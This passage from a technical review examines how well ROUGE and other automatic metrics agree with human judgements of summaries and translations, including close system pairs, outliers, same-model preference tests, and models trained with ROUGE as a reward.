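| ROUGE-WE | 0.774 | 0.644 | 0.016 |
| JS-2 | 0.871 | 0.887 | 0.284 |
| S3 | 0.799 | 0.744 | 0.096 |

In the top range, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L ranked about 59% of summary pairs in opposite order. Raising a summary's ROUGE-2 score there would therefore have lowered its ROUGE-L score more often than not.

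Peyrard concluded that neither the width of the top range nor its sample size explained the disagreement. Summaries in a narrower range are more similar and so harder to rank, but the top range covered 38% of the full span of scores, slightly more than the 35% covered by the summaries that judges had rated. It also contained more summaries per topic, about 102 compared with 50.

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), the group behind REALSumm, disputed this in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*. They took a sample of Peyrard's TAC summaries and generated new ones for CNN/DailyMail with the same algorithm. They averaged each summary's scores across six metrics and divided the range for each document into three parts of equal width. Agreement between metrics fell when they removed the bottom third and then the middle third, as Peyrard had found, but it was low in every third when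 they looked at each one separately. These are the values of tau for ROUGE-2 on the TAC data.

| ROUGE-2 compared with | Whole range | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| JS-2 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, which had a negative correlation in Peyrard's top range, agreed better in the top third than in the other two. Of the 15 pairs formed by the six metrics, none had its lowest agreement in the top third on the TAC data, but eight did on CNN/DailyMail, including MoverScore paired with each of the three ROUGE scores. The metrics may therefore disagree somewhat more in the top third on CNN/DailyMail, but any such effect is small compared with the loss of agreement from narrowing the range.

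The studies may differ partly because of how Peyrard selected his top summaries. He included any summary that beat LexRank on at least one metric, so the top range could include summaries with a high ROUGE-L score and a low ROUGE-2 score, or the reverse. This excluded summaries that scored poorly on every metric, which are the ones metrics most easily agree on.

This kind of selection can produce a negative correlation between unrelated scores. If two such scores are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, discarding every case in which both are below 0.5 leaves a Pearson correlation of −0.36 among the rest. The genetic algorithm probably strengthened the effect, because it produced summaries optimized for one metric at a time.

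Bhandari and colleagues re-examined another of Peyrard's tests. For a given summary, he found all the summaries that beat it on at least one metric and calculated the share that beat it on every metric. This share fell as the given summary improved, which he interpreted as growing disagreement among the metrics. Bhandari and colleagues replaced the metric scores with random numbers and got the same decline.

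The arithmetic explains why. Suppose five unrelated scores run evenly from 0 to 1, and a summary has the value $u$ on all of them. The share is then

$$\frac{(1-u)^5}{1-u^5}$$

This share is 0.33 when $u$ is 0.2 and 0.03 when $u$ is 0.5, even though the five scores are equally unrelated in both cases. So a fall in this share is not evidence that metrics disagree more about better summaries.

Bhandari and colleagues' comparison is the better test of whether a high score matters in itself, because their three groups came from the same process and covered equally wide score ranges. But it does not fully answer Peyrard's point. The summaries that TAC judges rated covered about as much of the scoring range as one of these groups, yet ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L had a tau of 0.53 on them, compared with 0.29 to 0.49 in the three groups. Width alone does not explain that gap, and the summaries also came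 from different sources. The rated ones came from real systems, some generally better than others, while the three groups contained summaries that an algorithm had tuned to particular metrics.

Grouping summaries into thirds by average score also creates a selection effect. Among summaries with nearly the same average, one that scores higher on some metrics must score lower on others. This lowers agreement between metrics in every third, so it matters more for judging how low the figures are than for comparing the thirds.

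Neither experiment measured agreement with people, but disagreement between two metrics limits how well both can match human rankings. When the metrics order a pair of summaries in opposite ways, only one of them can match the human order. If they disagree on a share $d$ of pairs and there are no ties, their average agreement rate with any human ranking cannot exceed $1 - d/2$. For ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L in Peyrard's top range, that limit is about 70%, so they cannot both agree closely with people there, although one could if the other agreed poorly.

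Later papers have sometimes overlooked this. *References Matter*, for example, cites Peyrard as showing that correlation with human judgements falls as summaries improve. Peyrard reported correlations with human scores only for the older TAC summaries, where ROUGE-2 had an average tau of 0.39 with responsiveness and 0.45 with the Pyramid scores.

### Pairs of systems with close ROUGE scores

In 2022, Deutsch and colleagues re-examined human judgements, choosing pairs of systems by the gap between their ROUGE scores to match how researchers use the metric. They surveyed 23 summarization papers from 2020 and 2021 and found that the two best models in each differed by an average of 0.49 ROUGE-1 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The largest difference was 1.28. Systems in SummEval and REALSumm are often much further apart, with some gaps of 5 points or more.

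The researchers calculated tau for all pairs of systems, then only for pairs less than 0.5 points apart on ROUGE-1.

| Dataset | All pairs | Pairs less than 0.5 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.00 |

A tau of 0.08 means that ROUGE and the human judges agreed on about 54% of pairs. On this evidence, a typical published gain in ROUGE-1 is almost useless for predicting which system people would rate higher. When the gaps were large, ROUGE ranked the systems almost exactly as the judges did.

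The figures for close pairs are uncertain. SummEval's 16 systems form 120 pairs, and about 24 of these (20%) were less than 0.5 points apart. If those 24 pairs were independent, a tau of 0.08 would have a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.5, which includes the tau of 0.45 for all pairs. The pairs share systems, so they aren't independent and the interval is only a rough guide. The fall on REALSumm is larger and harder to attribute to chance.

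The human rankings are also uncertain, because they rest on only 100 articles. When Deutsch and colleagues drew two random sets of 100 articles, the tau between the two human rankings of the systems was only about 0.80 to 0.85. Most of the systems that swapped order were probably similar in quality. The researchers acknowledged that there might be too few judgements to settle how well ROUGE ranks such systems.

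The design also pushes the result towards chance. Deutsch and colleagues chose pairs by the metric's own scores, and a very small gap carries little information even when the metric is good. Suppose the true difference in quality between two systems varies with standard deviation $s$, and the metric adds a random error with standard deviation $t$, both normally distributed. If the metric shows a gap of $\delta$, the probability that the higher-scoring system really is better is

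$$\Phi\left(\frac{\delta\, s}{t\sqrt{s^2+t^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals 0.5 at zero. As $\delta$ shrinks, the probability approaches 50% for any metric that makes errors at all.

With $s = 3$ and $t = 1$, for example, the metric would order about 90% of all pairs correctly (a tau of 0.80), but only about 59% of pairs less than 0.5 points apart (a tau of 0.19). Errors in the human scores would lower agreement further. Agreement should therefore be expected to fall steeply among close pairs whether the metric is good or bad.

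The result shows that a reader can place very little trust in a gain of half a ROUGE point reported in a research paper. Choosing pairs by the size of the ROUGE gap makes sense for testing this. The result does not show that ROUGE is less reliable for good systems, since two weak systems can have close scores too.

Metrics can still differ in how much of their agreement with human judgments they keep when scores are close. On the 20% of SummEval pairs with the closest BERTScores, BERTScore had a tau of 0.42, compared with 0.77 over all pairs. ROUGE-1 had a tau of 0.08 on the 20% of pairs with the closest ROUGE-1 scores. Each of these subsets has only about 24 pairs, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

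Deutsch and colleagues argued that many small gains in ROUGE would probably add up to better systems over time, even though some of the gains were not real.

Mathur and colleagues found a similar pattern for BLEU in 1,362 comparisons between translation systems. When BLEU showed a statistically significant difference of up to 3 points, human raters found no significant difference in more than half of the cases. For differences of 3 to 5 points, this still happened in about a quarter of cases. Most published gains at the time were between 1 and 2 points.

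### Outliers and separate groups

If close comparisons are so difficult, the high correlations in other studies must come largely from comparisons between systems that are far apart. A single very poor system can be enough, as it was in Huang and colleagues' summarization data. Mathur and colleagues developed a rule for finding such outliers. For each system they took the human score $h$ and calculated

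$$z = \frac{h - \mathrm{median}(h)}{1.483 \times \mathrm{median}\,\lvert h - \mathrm{median}(h)\rvert}$$

They removed any system with $z$ above 2.5 or below −2.5. The rule uses medians because an extreme score would distort the mean and standard deviation. The table gives the Pearson correlation between BLEU and the human scores for four of the language pairs that had outliers.

| Translation task | Systems | Outliers | With outliers | Without outliers |
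|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 22 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to Kazakh | 11 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Lithuanian to English | 11 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gujarati to English | 11 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The most extreme case was YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with the source sentence and uses no reference. For English to German, its correlation with the human scores was 0.92 across all 22 systems and −0.01 without the two outliers. Its scores separated one very bad system from the others but gave no useful information about the rest.

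Removing outliers does not always lower a correlation. For Gujarati-to-English translation, it raised BLEU's correlation because BLEU had scored the outlier too high. Mathur and colleagues therefore advised against reporting only the correlation without outliers, since it is also useful to know when a metric fails on a very poor system.

More recent translation studies have restricted the comparison to good outputs. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) tested metrics on English-to-German translations of the same source text, then repeated the test with an equal-sized sample of translations without major errors. BLEU's Spearman correlation with the human scores fell from 0.30 to 0.15, and the correlations of the other 13 metrics fell too. Many of the good translations had identical or nearly identical human scores, so there were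 few differences for a metric to rank.

Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, found much the same with newer models. Experts scored 60 translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen by three large language models released in 2025. ROUGE-L had a Pearson correlation of 0.34 with their scores overall, but none of the seven metrics tested, including ROUGE-L, could distinguish among the high-quality translations. A few disastrous translations, mostly of two passages full of rare drug names, accounted for much of the variation in quality.

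Neither study ran the same test on uniformly bad translations, so neither can separate the effect of high quality from the effect of similar quality. The summarization dataset *SQuALITY* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2022) comes closer. Hired writers summarized science fiction stories in answer to questions about them. For 100 questions, three workers rated one human summary and two machine summaries on a scale from 1 to 100. The machine summaries came from BART and a version of BART that first retrieved relevant sentences from the story. The two models averaged 18 and 28 for overall quality, while the human summaries averaged 91.

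Wang and colleagues then calculated the Pearson correlation between ROUGE and the ratings within each group and for all 300 summaries together.

| Metric | 200 machine summaries | 100 human summaries | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| ROUGE-2 | −0.08 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The human summaries got higher average scores from both ROUGE and the raters, which was enough to produce a substantial correlation in the combined data. Within either group, none of the correlations was statistically significant. BERTScore followed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.06 and 0.01 within the groups and 0.69 in the combined data.

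ROUGE also greatly understated the difference between the groups. The better BART model scored 41.5 on ROUGE-1 and the human summaries scored 46.6, a gap of about 5 points, whereas the raters saw a gap of 63. This is partly because the researchers used each summary's highest score against any of its references, and machine summaries had four references while human summaries had three, which slightly favoured the machines.

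ROUGE did no better at ranking the machine summaries, most of which were poor, which counts against the idea that it fails only on good summaries. If the 200 machine summaries are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the ROUGE-1 correlation runs from about −0.21 to 0.07, which excludes even a modest positive correlation. ROUGE still ranked the system averages in the same order as the raters did, with the human writers first, BART with retrieval second and plain BART last.

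## Human choices between two summaries from the same model

Much of ROUGE's success in the correlation studies came from separating strong systems from weak ones. A stricter test compares two summaries from the same model, so differences between systems can't raise ROUGE's agreement with people. Stiennon and colleagues ran this test on supervised models and on a model trained with human feedback. Their results are the most direct evidence that ROUGE's agreement with people can fall as models improve, although they cover only one human-feedback model.

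### How the test worked

A language model picks each token at random, favoring more probable ones, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so it writes the same summary every time. At 0.7, the setting for the Reddit posts, it can write different summaries of the same post. Labelers chose one summary from each pair of these samples, and Stiennon and colleagues counted how often ROUGE gave the chosen summary the higher score.

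Both summaries in each pair came from the same model at the same temperature, so differences between models could not affect the result. Suppose people preferred model A's summaries to model B's 80% of the time, and A's summaries always scored higher on ROUGE. Suppose also that ROUGE did not distinguish A's good summaries from its bad ones. ROUGE would still agree with people on 80% of pairs with one summary from each model, but on only 50% of pairs where A wrote both.

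The researchers tested several other measures in the same way. Their reward models score a summary using the post, without a reference. The length measure always picks the longer summary. The copying measure picks the summary with the larger share of word pairs that also occur in the post in the same order. Log probability picks the summary to which a supervised model assigns a higher probability, so it roughly measures how much a summary resembles the references in general.

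The table shows the percentage of the time each measure matched a labeler's choice, with one standard error. The first three columns are for TL;DR, and the last is for a model trained on CNN/DailyMail and sampled at temperature 0.3.

| Compared with a labeler | 1.3B supervised | 6.7B supervised | 6.7B human-feedback | 6.7B supervised, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 68.6 ± 1.7 | 70.8 ± 2.6 | 60.4 ± 5.9 | 66.9 ± 4.3 |
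| 6.7B reward model | 70.8 ± 1.8 | 69.7 ± 1.1 | 62.3 ± 2.1 | 66.5 ± 1.3 |
| ROUGE | 57.7 ± 1.3 | 56.9 ± 0.6 | 49.9 ± 2.1 | 55.2 ± 1.4 |
| Length | 54.4 ± 1.3 | 56.9 ± 0.6 | 55.8 ± 2.2 | 62.4 ± 1.4 |
| Copying | 58.0 ± 1.2 | 56.4 ± 0.6 | 52.7 ± 2.1 | 49.6 ± 1.4 |
| Log probability (6.7B supervised) | 61.9 ± 2.1 | 54.3 ± 1.2 | 47.3 ± 2.2 | 47.6 ± 1.4 |

### The fall from 57% to 50%

ROUGE's agreement with labelers fell by 7.0 points between the two 6.7B models on TL;DR. The standard error of that difference is $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 2.1^2} \approx 2.2$ points, so the difference is about three standard errors. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce a difference this large about once in 700 tries.

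The figure for the human-feedback model is much less certain than the one for the 6.7B supervised model. Its standard error is equivalent to that from about 570 independent choices, compared with roughly 7,000 for the supervised model. The 95% interval for the human-feedback model runs from about 46% to 54%, so ROUGE may still pick the summary people preferred slightly more often than chance.

ROUGE agreed with human choices about as often for the 6.7B supervised model as for the 1.3B one, so model size alone did not lower the agreement. The difference of 0.8 points is well within the margin of error. Agreement fell only for the model trained with human feedback.

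ROUGE was a weak predictor of human preferences even before its agreement with them fell. On summaries from the 6.7B supervised model, it matched labelers' choices no more often than a rule that always picks the longer summary, which requires no reference. On CNN/DailyMail, the length rule matched their choices about 7 percentage points more often than ROUGE did.

ROUGE itself tended to favour length, giving the longer summary the higher score in 60.2% of pairs from the 6.7B supervised model. Labelers chose the longer summary in 56.9%. If ROUGE and the labelers had nothing else in common, they would agree on

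$$0.602 \times 0.569 + 0.398 \times 0.431 \approx 0.514$$

or 51.4% of pairs. The actual rate was 56.9%, so ROUGE was also detecting something that people valued besides length. On the human-feedback model, ROUGE favoured the longer summary only 50.3% of the time and had no detectable agreement with labelers.

Log probability showed a similar pattern. Every extra token lowers a summary's total probability, so this measure picked the shorter summary in about 70% of pairs from the human-feedback model, while labelers tended to prefer the longer one. The same calculation predicts agreement of 47.7% from length alone, close to the 47.3% that Stiennon and colleagues found. For the 6.7B supervised model, length alone predicts 46.7%, but actual agreement was 54.3%. Resemblance to the references therefore gave some indication of quality among the supervised model's summaries, but apparently none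 among those of the human-feedback model.

### Harder pairs for people too

Labelers also agreed less with each other on the human-feedback model's summaries, 60.4% of the time compared with 70.8%. The drop is only 1.6 standard errors, and the lower figure has a large standard error, consistent with about 70 comparisons. But other results also show lower agreement. It fell by 7.4 points for the 6.7B reward model and by about 10 for a smaller one. The researchers agreed on only about 65% of pairs sampled from a single human-feedback model, compared with about 80% when one summary was a reference and the other came from a supervised model.

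Choosing between two summaries from the human-feedback model can be hard for a labeler when they are similar and contain similar mistakes. In one example, a pet owner had written that Comfortis was the only flea treatment that worked, but worried that it might harm the dogs. One summary wrongly listed Comfortis among the products to which fleas were becoming resistant. The other wrongly said that nothing had worked, then added that Comfortis was not a long-term solution. Both included a request for other owners' experience.

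Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examined this problem in the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released. In one comparison, 22 votes split evenly between two summaries of a question about a road trip. Both summaries included the choice between visiting childhood places and visiting new ones. In another comparison, all 22 votes went to the same summary. Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends heavily on how much the two summaries differ in quality.

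They also trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons, selected by how much labelers had agreed. The model trained on the lowest-agreement set learned more slowly than the others and was clearly less accurate on new comparisons. If a reward model learns little from choices that labelers often disagree on, ROUGE is unlikely to predict those choices well either.

Some of ROUGE's fall may therefore come from harder pairs, though estimating how much requires assuming how often labelers choose at random. But harder pairs did not affect every measure equally. The 6.7B reward model stayed about 12 points above chance, and the length rule lost only about 1 point.

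The reward model had an advantage over ROUGE because Stiennon and colleagues had trained it on their own labelers' choices. Its 62.3% agreement shows that those choices were still partly predictable, but a metric without such training might not have predicted them as well.

Disagreement among labelers also lowers the agreement rate for every measure, because a single labeler may make a choice that most others would reject. Stiennon and colleagues therefore compared ROUGE with the majority choice of at least three labelers. ROUGE agreed with the majority 66.7% of the time for the 6.7B supervised model and 75.0% for the CNN/DailyMail model, both well above the rates for single labelers. For the 1.3B model, the rate was 59.0%, barely higher than for single labelers.

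For the human-feedback model, ROUGE matched the majority only 35.0% of the time, but the standard error of 10.5 points suggests that this figure comes from about 20 comparisons. Coin flips would match the majority in 7 or fewer of 20 comparisons about 13% of the time, so the result is too uncertain to show that ROUGE gives higher scores to the worse summaries.

### How far the result applies

The evidence that ROUGE's agreement with human choices falls comes from one human-feedback model and one dataset. Stiennon and colleagues ran no same-model test of a human-feedback model on news articles, so the CNN/DailyMail figures cannot show whether agreement would also fall there. With references of only 24 to 48 tokens, two summaries may differ by one or two facts, which leaves ROUGE few word matches to tell them apart. Longer summaries might give it more.

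Each post also had only one reference, and Stiennon and colleagues labelled the metric simply "ROUGE" in their agreement tables. The results therefore do not show whether more references or another version of ROUGE would have agreed more often with human choices.

Summaries sampled at temperature 0.7 vary enough to compare, but the researchers found that summaries at very low temperatures were better, and they used temperature 0 for their main human evaluations. The same-model test therefore measures how well ROUGE ranks a model's more random summaries, which may differ in quality more than the ones a user would normally see.

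### ROUGE scores of whole models

Stiennon and colleagues also found that, at temperature 0, their human-feedback models had slightly lower average ROUGE scores on TL;DR than their supervised models, although labelers clearly preferred the human-feedback models' summaries. Labelers gave the top overall rating, 7 out of 7, to 45% of the summaries from the 6.7B human-feedback model and 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size. The human-feedback model's summaries were longer, but this explained only about a third of the gap between the two models in labelers' preferences.

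The ROUGE ranking also depended on the sampling temperature. At higher temperatures, the human-feedback models scored above the supervised ones. For the supervised models, lowering the temperature changed ROUGE more than increasing the model's size did. A researcher comparing the two training methods by ROUGE could therefore find either one better, depending on the temperature, which is unrelated to the training.

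ROUGE matched labelers' ratings better on CNN/DailyMail. When models trained only on Reddit posts summarized these news articles, labelers gave the human-feedback models average overall ratings of 4.86 (1.3B) and 5.25 (6.7B), compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for the supervised models of the same sizes. The human-feedback models also had higher ROUGE scores. ROUGE and the labelers' ratings also agreed on two models trained on the news references. T5 (11B) had a ROUGE-1 score of 43.5 and a rating of 5.92, while a 6.7B supervised model had a score of 42.5 and a rating of 5.40.

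The order of the models' ROUGE scores was more reliable than the sizes of the gaps between them. The 6.7B model trained on news references scored much higher on ROUGE than the 6.7B human-feedback model trained on Reddit, but labelers rated it only 0.15 points higher. The human-feedback model's summaries averaged 175 characters, while the references averaged 314, so even an excellent summary of that length could not include most of the reference's words.

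Average scores for whole models cannot show whether ROUGE picks the better of two summaries by the same model. An anonymous reviewer of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), the conference version of the study, suggested that these results showed a strong correlation, since the model received both high human ratings and high ROUGE scores. The argument has some force for the news models, but on TL;DR, average ROUGE scores and human ratings moved in opposite directions.

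### An earlier experiment with human feedback

A year earlier, several of the same researchers had found a sharper conflict between ROUGE and human choices. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on up to 60,000 human comparisons per dataset. In each comparison, a labeler picked the best of four summaries. Unlike the later human-feedback models, the main version was not first trained to imitate reference summaries.

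To compare two models, the researchers had each summarize 1,024 articles or posts, and a majority of three labelers decided each case. The table shows four of these comparisons. The ROUGE figures are averages of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and the percentages are the share of cases each side won. "Lead-3" is a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the source.

| Contest | TL;DR: ROUGE | TL;DR: wins | CNN/DailyMail: ROUGE | CNN/DailyMail: wins |
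|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback vs. untrained for summarization | 11.2 vs. 10.6 | 96% vs. 4% | 28.7 vs. 20.6 | 91% vs. 9% |
| Human feedback vs. supervised | 11.2 vs. 11.9 | 97% vs. 3% | 28.7 vs. 31.1 | 80% vs. 20% |
| Human feedback vs. supervised plus human feedback | 11.2 vs. 12.5 | 80% vs. 20% | 28.7 vs. 31.6 | 74% vs. 26% |
| Lead-3 vs. supervised | 11.8 vs. 11.9 | 97% vs. 3% | 31.6 vs. 31.1 | 89% vs. 11% |

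ROUGE scored the human-feedback model above the untrained one, as labelers did. But it also scored the supervised model above the human-feedback model on both datasets, while labelers preferred the human-feedback model by wide margins. Across all 18 comparisons between models or with lead-3, labelers preferred the summaries with the higher average ROUGE score in 10. Several comparisons were close, and most involved the same human-feedback model, so this count is only a rough indication of how well ROUGE performed.

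The labelers' preferences in this experiment are open to question. Ziegler and colleagues called the human-feedback model a "smart copier" because it copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% on CNN/DailyMail, though it learned to skip greetings and other irrelevant openings. Copying made the summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the model's summaries on TL;DR and 29 on CNN/DailyMail contained only supported statements, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model.

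Labelers may have had good reason to prefer accurate copies to inaccurate paraphrases. But Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were checking for copied text, which is quick to do, rather than judging quality as the researchers intended. On TL;DR, two researchers picked the same summary out of four about 61% of the time, while two labelers did so only 46% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

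The conflict with ROUGE may therefore reflect faults in the human judgements as well as in the metric. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training labelers more closely, answering their questions and collecting comparisons in large batches, which made quality easier to control. Labelers and researchers in this later study agreed on 77% of pairs from the 1.3B supervised model, so the study's agreement rates are stronger evidence about ROUGE than the earlier ones.

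### Later work with the released comparisons

Later studies of the released comparisons have mostly asked other questions, so the evidence for the fall from 57% to 50% still appears to come only from the original experiment. The closest to a replication is *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which rebuilt the training process with openly available models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. ROUGE scores rose with the size of the supervised models, as in the original study. The human-feedback models beat the supervised ones at every summary length, but the judge was GPT-3.5, a language model, so these results do not show how often ROUGE agrees with people.

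The released data could be used to check directly whether ROUGE fails because the choices are close, since they record which model wrote each summary and, for the validation comparisons, how confident the labelers were. *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a sample of 5,000 of these comparisons, labelers considered the chosen summary only "possibly" better in 26% of pairs and "definitely" better in 30%. If ROUGE still matched the labelers' choices only half the time on the "definitely" pairs from a human-feedback model, close calls would be a poor explanation for its failure.

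Hu and colleagues also used GPT-4 to identify features of the summaries and estimated which ones made labelers more likely to choose a summary. Labelers' favourite features varied between datasets, but they consistently disliked summaries that were too brief, strayed from the main point or invented facts. ROUGE can penalise brevity but cannot directly detect invented facts.

Reward models remain the stronger predictors of human choices in later work. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports that a reward model trained on human choices matched 79.3% of new human choices between summaries, and one trained on an AI system's choices matched 74.2%. These rates are not directly comparable with those for same-model pairs, which exclude the easier comparisons between a strong model's summary and a weak model's.

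Gooding and Mansoor tested their reward models against experts' ratings of the SummEval news summaries. The model trained on comparisons with a range of agreement levels had a Kendall's tau of 0.74 for relevance, compared with 0.41 for ROUGE-1. The model trained on the lowest-agreement comparisons reached only 0.09. A metric trained on human choices can therefore be better than ROUGE if enough of those choices are clear.

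Word overlap can still track human preferences in some conditions. *BLEUBERI* (2025) tested BLEU on answers to general instructions, using references written by strong language models. BLEU agreed with human preferences nearly as well as leading reward models did, and it improved with more references, especially from more powerful models. The task was not summarization, but the result suggests that ROUGE may do poorly on TL;DR partly because it has only one reference, written by the post's author, as well as because it counts shared words.

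## Experiments that train or select summaries for high ROUGE

Most of the studies so far tested ROUGE on summaries that nobody had chosen for their ROUGE scores. A harder test is to optimise ROUGE, either by training a model to write high-scoring summaries or by generating many summaries and keeping the highest-scoring one.

Suppose one summary in a thousand repeats the reference's words in a form no reader would accept. It hardly affects the correlation between ROUGE and human ratings. But if it has the highest ROUGE score, a program that selects by ROUGE will keep it and discard the other 999, and training on ROUGE will make summaries like it more common. Optimisation therefore favours the summaries whose scores most overstate their quality. Peyrard's genetic algorithm also produced summaries with high metric scores, but nobody rated them. Several other experiments included human ratings.

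### ROUGE as a training reward

In supervised training, a summarizer learns to predict each word of the reference from the correct words before it, but in use it has to continue from its own words, which may contain mistakes. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, recounts how researchers in translation, image captioning and summarization tried to remove this mismatch by using the evaluation metric as the reward in reinforcement learning.

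Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, did this with ROUGE-L on CNN/DailyMail. For each article, the model wrote one summary $\hat{y}$ by always taking the most probable next word, and another, $y^s$, by sampling words at random according to their probabilities. Training then reduced the loss

$$L_{RL} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big) \sum_t \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \ldots, y^s_{t-1}, x)$$

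where $r$ is the ROUGE-L score and $x$ is the article. If the sampled summary scored higher than the other one, training made its words more probable. If it scored lower, training made them less probable.

Paulus and colleagues expected that a model could raise its ROUGE score without becoming more readable. They therefore also trained a mixed version, which combined this loss with the usual supervised loss:

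$$L_{mixed} = \gamma L_{RL} + (1 - \gamma) L_{ML}$$

They set $\gamma$ to 0.9984. The two losses differ greatly in size, so this doesn't mean that the supervised part was negligible.

For 100 test articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 on readability and relevance.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
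| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE-L had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the lowest human ratings. Its readability was more than 2.5 points below that of the supervised model. ROUGE-L ranked only one of the three pairs of models in the same order as the raters did, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.33.

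A summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button shows how this happened. It began with two sentences copied almost exactly from the article, then broke into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has" and "In 11 races". Several fragments were pieces of one sentence in the reference, which said that Hamilton had out-qualified and finished ahead of his teammate Nico Rosberg at every race. Standard ROUGE software ignores punctuation, so a full stop in the middle of a phrase does not lower the score. The summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the supervised model's summary and 44.0 for the mixed model's.

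The fragments appeared even though Paulus and colleagues prevented their models from repeating any three-word sequence within a summary. Switching the reward to ROUGE-2 did not help either. The summaries almost always ran to the maximum length, and many ended mid-sentence.

The mixed model's results are evidence in ROUGE's favour. It scored higher than the supervised model on all three versions of ROUGE and on both human ratings. The gains in the ratings were only about 0.3 points, and Paulus and colleagues gave no margin of error, so they may be due to chance. But the results suggest that a ROUGE reward does little harm to summaries, and may improve them, when another part of the training keeps the text fluent.

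In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) tried another way to limit the damage from training on ROUGE. They added one reward that gave more weight to important words and another for statements that followed logically from the reference. Raters found the resulting summaries more relevant and readable than those of a supervised model from 2017. The comparison did not include a model trained on ROUGE alone, so it cannot show how much the extra rewards helped.

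Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, used ROUGE only to train the part of their system that selects sentences from the article. A separate component, trained on reference summaries, rewrote the selected sentences. Such a system can select the wrong sentences, but training on ROUGE cannot make it write fragments. Raters preferred the summaries from Chen and Bansal's system to those of the same 2017 model on both relevance and readability.

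### ROUGE against a reward learned from ratings

Those comparisons show that a ROUGE reward can improve on supervised training, but another reward might do better. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, retrained Chen and Bansal's system with a reward learned from human ratings. The ratings came from an existing dataset of 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN/DailyMail articles, in which five crowd workers rated each summary from −1 to 1.

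Before training on these rewards, Böhm and colleagues checked how well each identified good summaries. They counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it was among the best two of the five for its article. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-L identified as good met this definition, and ROUGE-L missed more than half of those that did. For the best learned reward, 56% of the summaries it identified as good met the definition, and it found 61% of all the good summaries. Its Spearman correlation with the ratings of individual summaries was 0.51, compared with 0.27 for ROUGE-L.

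Böhm and colleagues distinguished a good evaluation metric, which has to rank summaries of every quality, from a good reward, which mainly has to separate the best summaries from the mediocre and bad ones. ROUGE could rank whole systems well and still be a poor reward. In their data, summaries with the highest possible human rating had about the same ROUGE-2 scores as lower-rated ones.

They then trained the sentence selector twice, once with each reward, and left the rewriting component unchanged. Three people rated the two resulting summaries of each of 20 articles from 1 to 3.

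| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Human rating | Rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 17.8 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% of articles |
| Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 17.4 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% of articles |

The percentages correspond to 3 and 15 articles, with two ties. If neither reward were better, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Length is unlikely to explain the difference, because Böhm and colleagues limited the new system's summaries to roughly the length of the original system's. Repetition probably explains some of it, since six of the summaries from the ROUGE-trained system contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the other.

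A second experiment compared three systems that only copied sentences. Five people rated summaries of 30 articles on the same scale.

| System | Reward | ROUGE-1 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Bansal's, without rewriting | ROUGE | 41.5 | 1.66 |
| Refresh | ROUGE | 40.0 | 2.27 |
| NeuralTD | Learned from ratings | 39.6 | 2.52 |

The raters ranked the systems in the opposite order to ROUGE-1. This comparison isolates the effect of the reward less well than the first, because the systems also differ in design. NeuralTD also received a bonus for choosing any of an article's first three sentences, which are often a good summary of a news story. The large gap between the two ROUGE-trained systems shows that quality depended on more than the reward. Böhm and colleagues thought Chen and Bansal's system had higher ROUGE scores because it wrote longer summaries.

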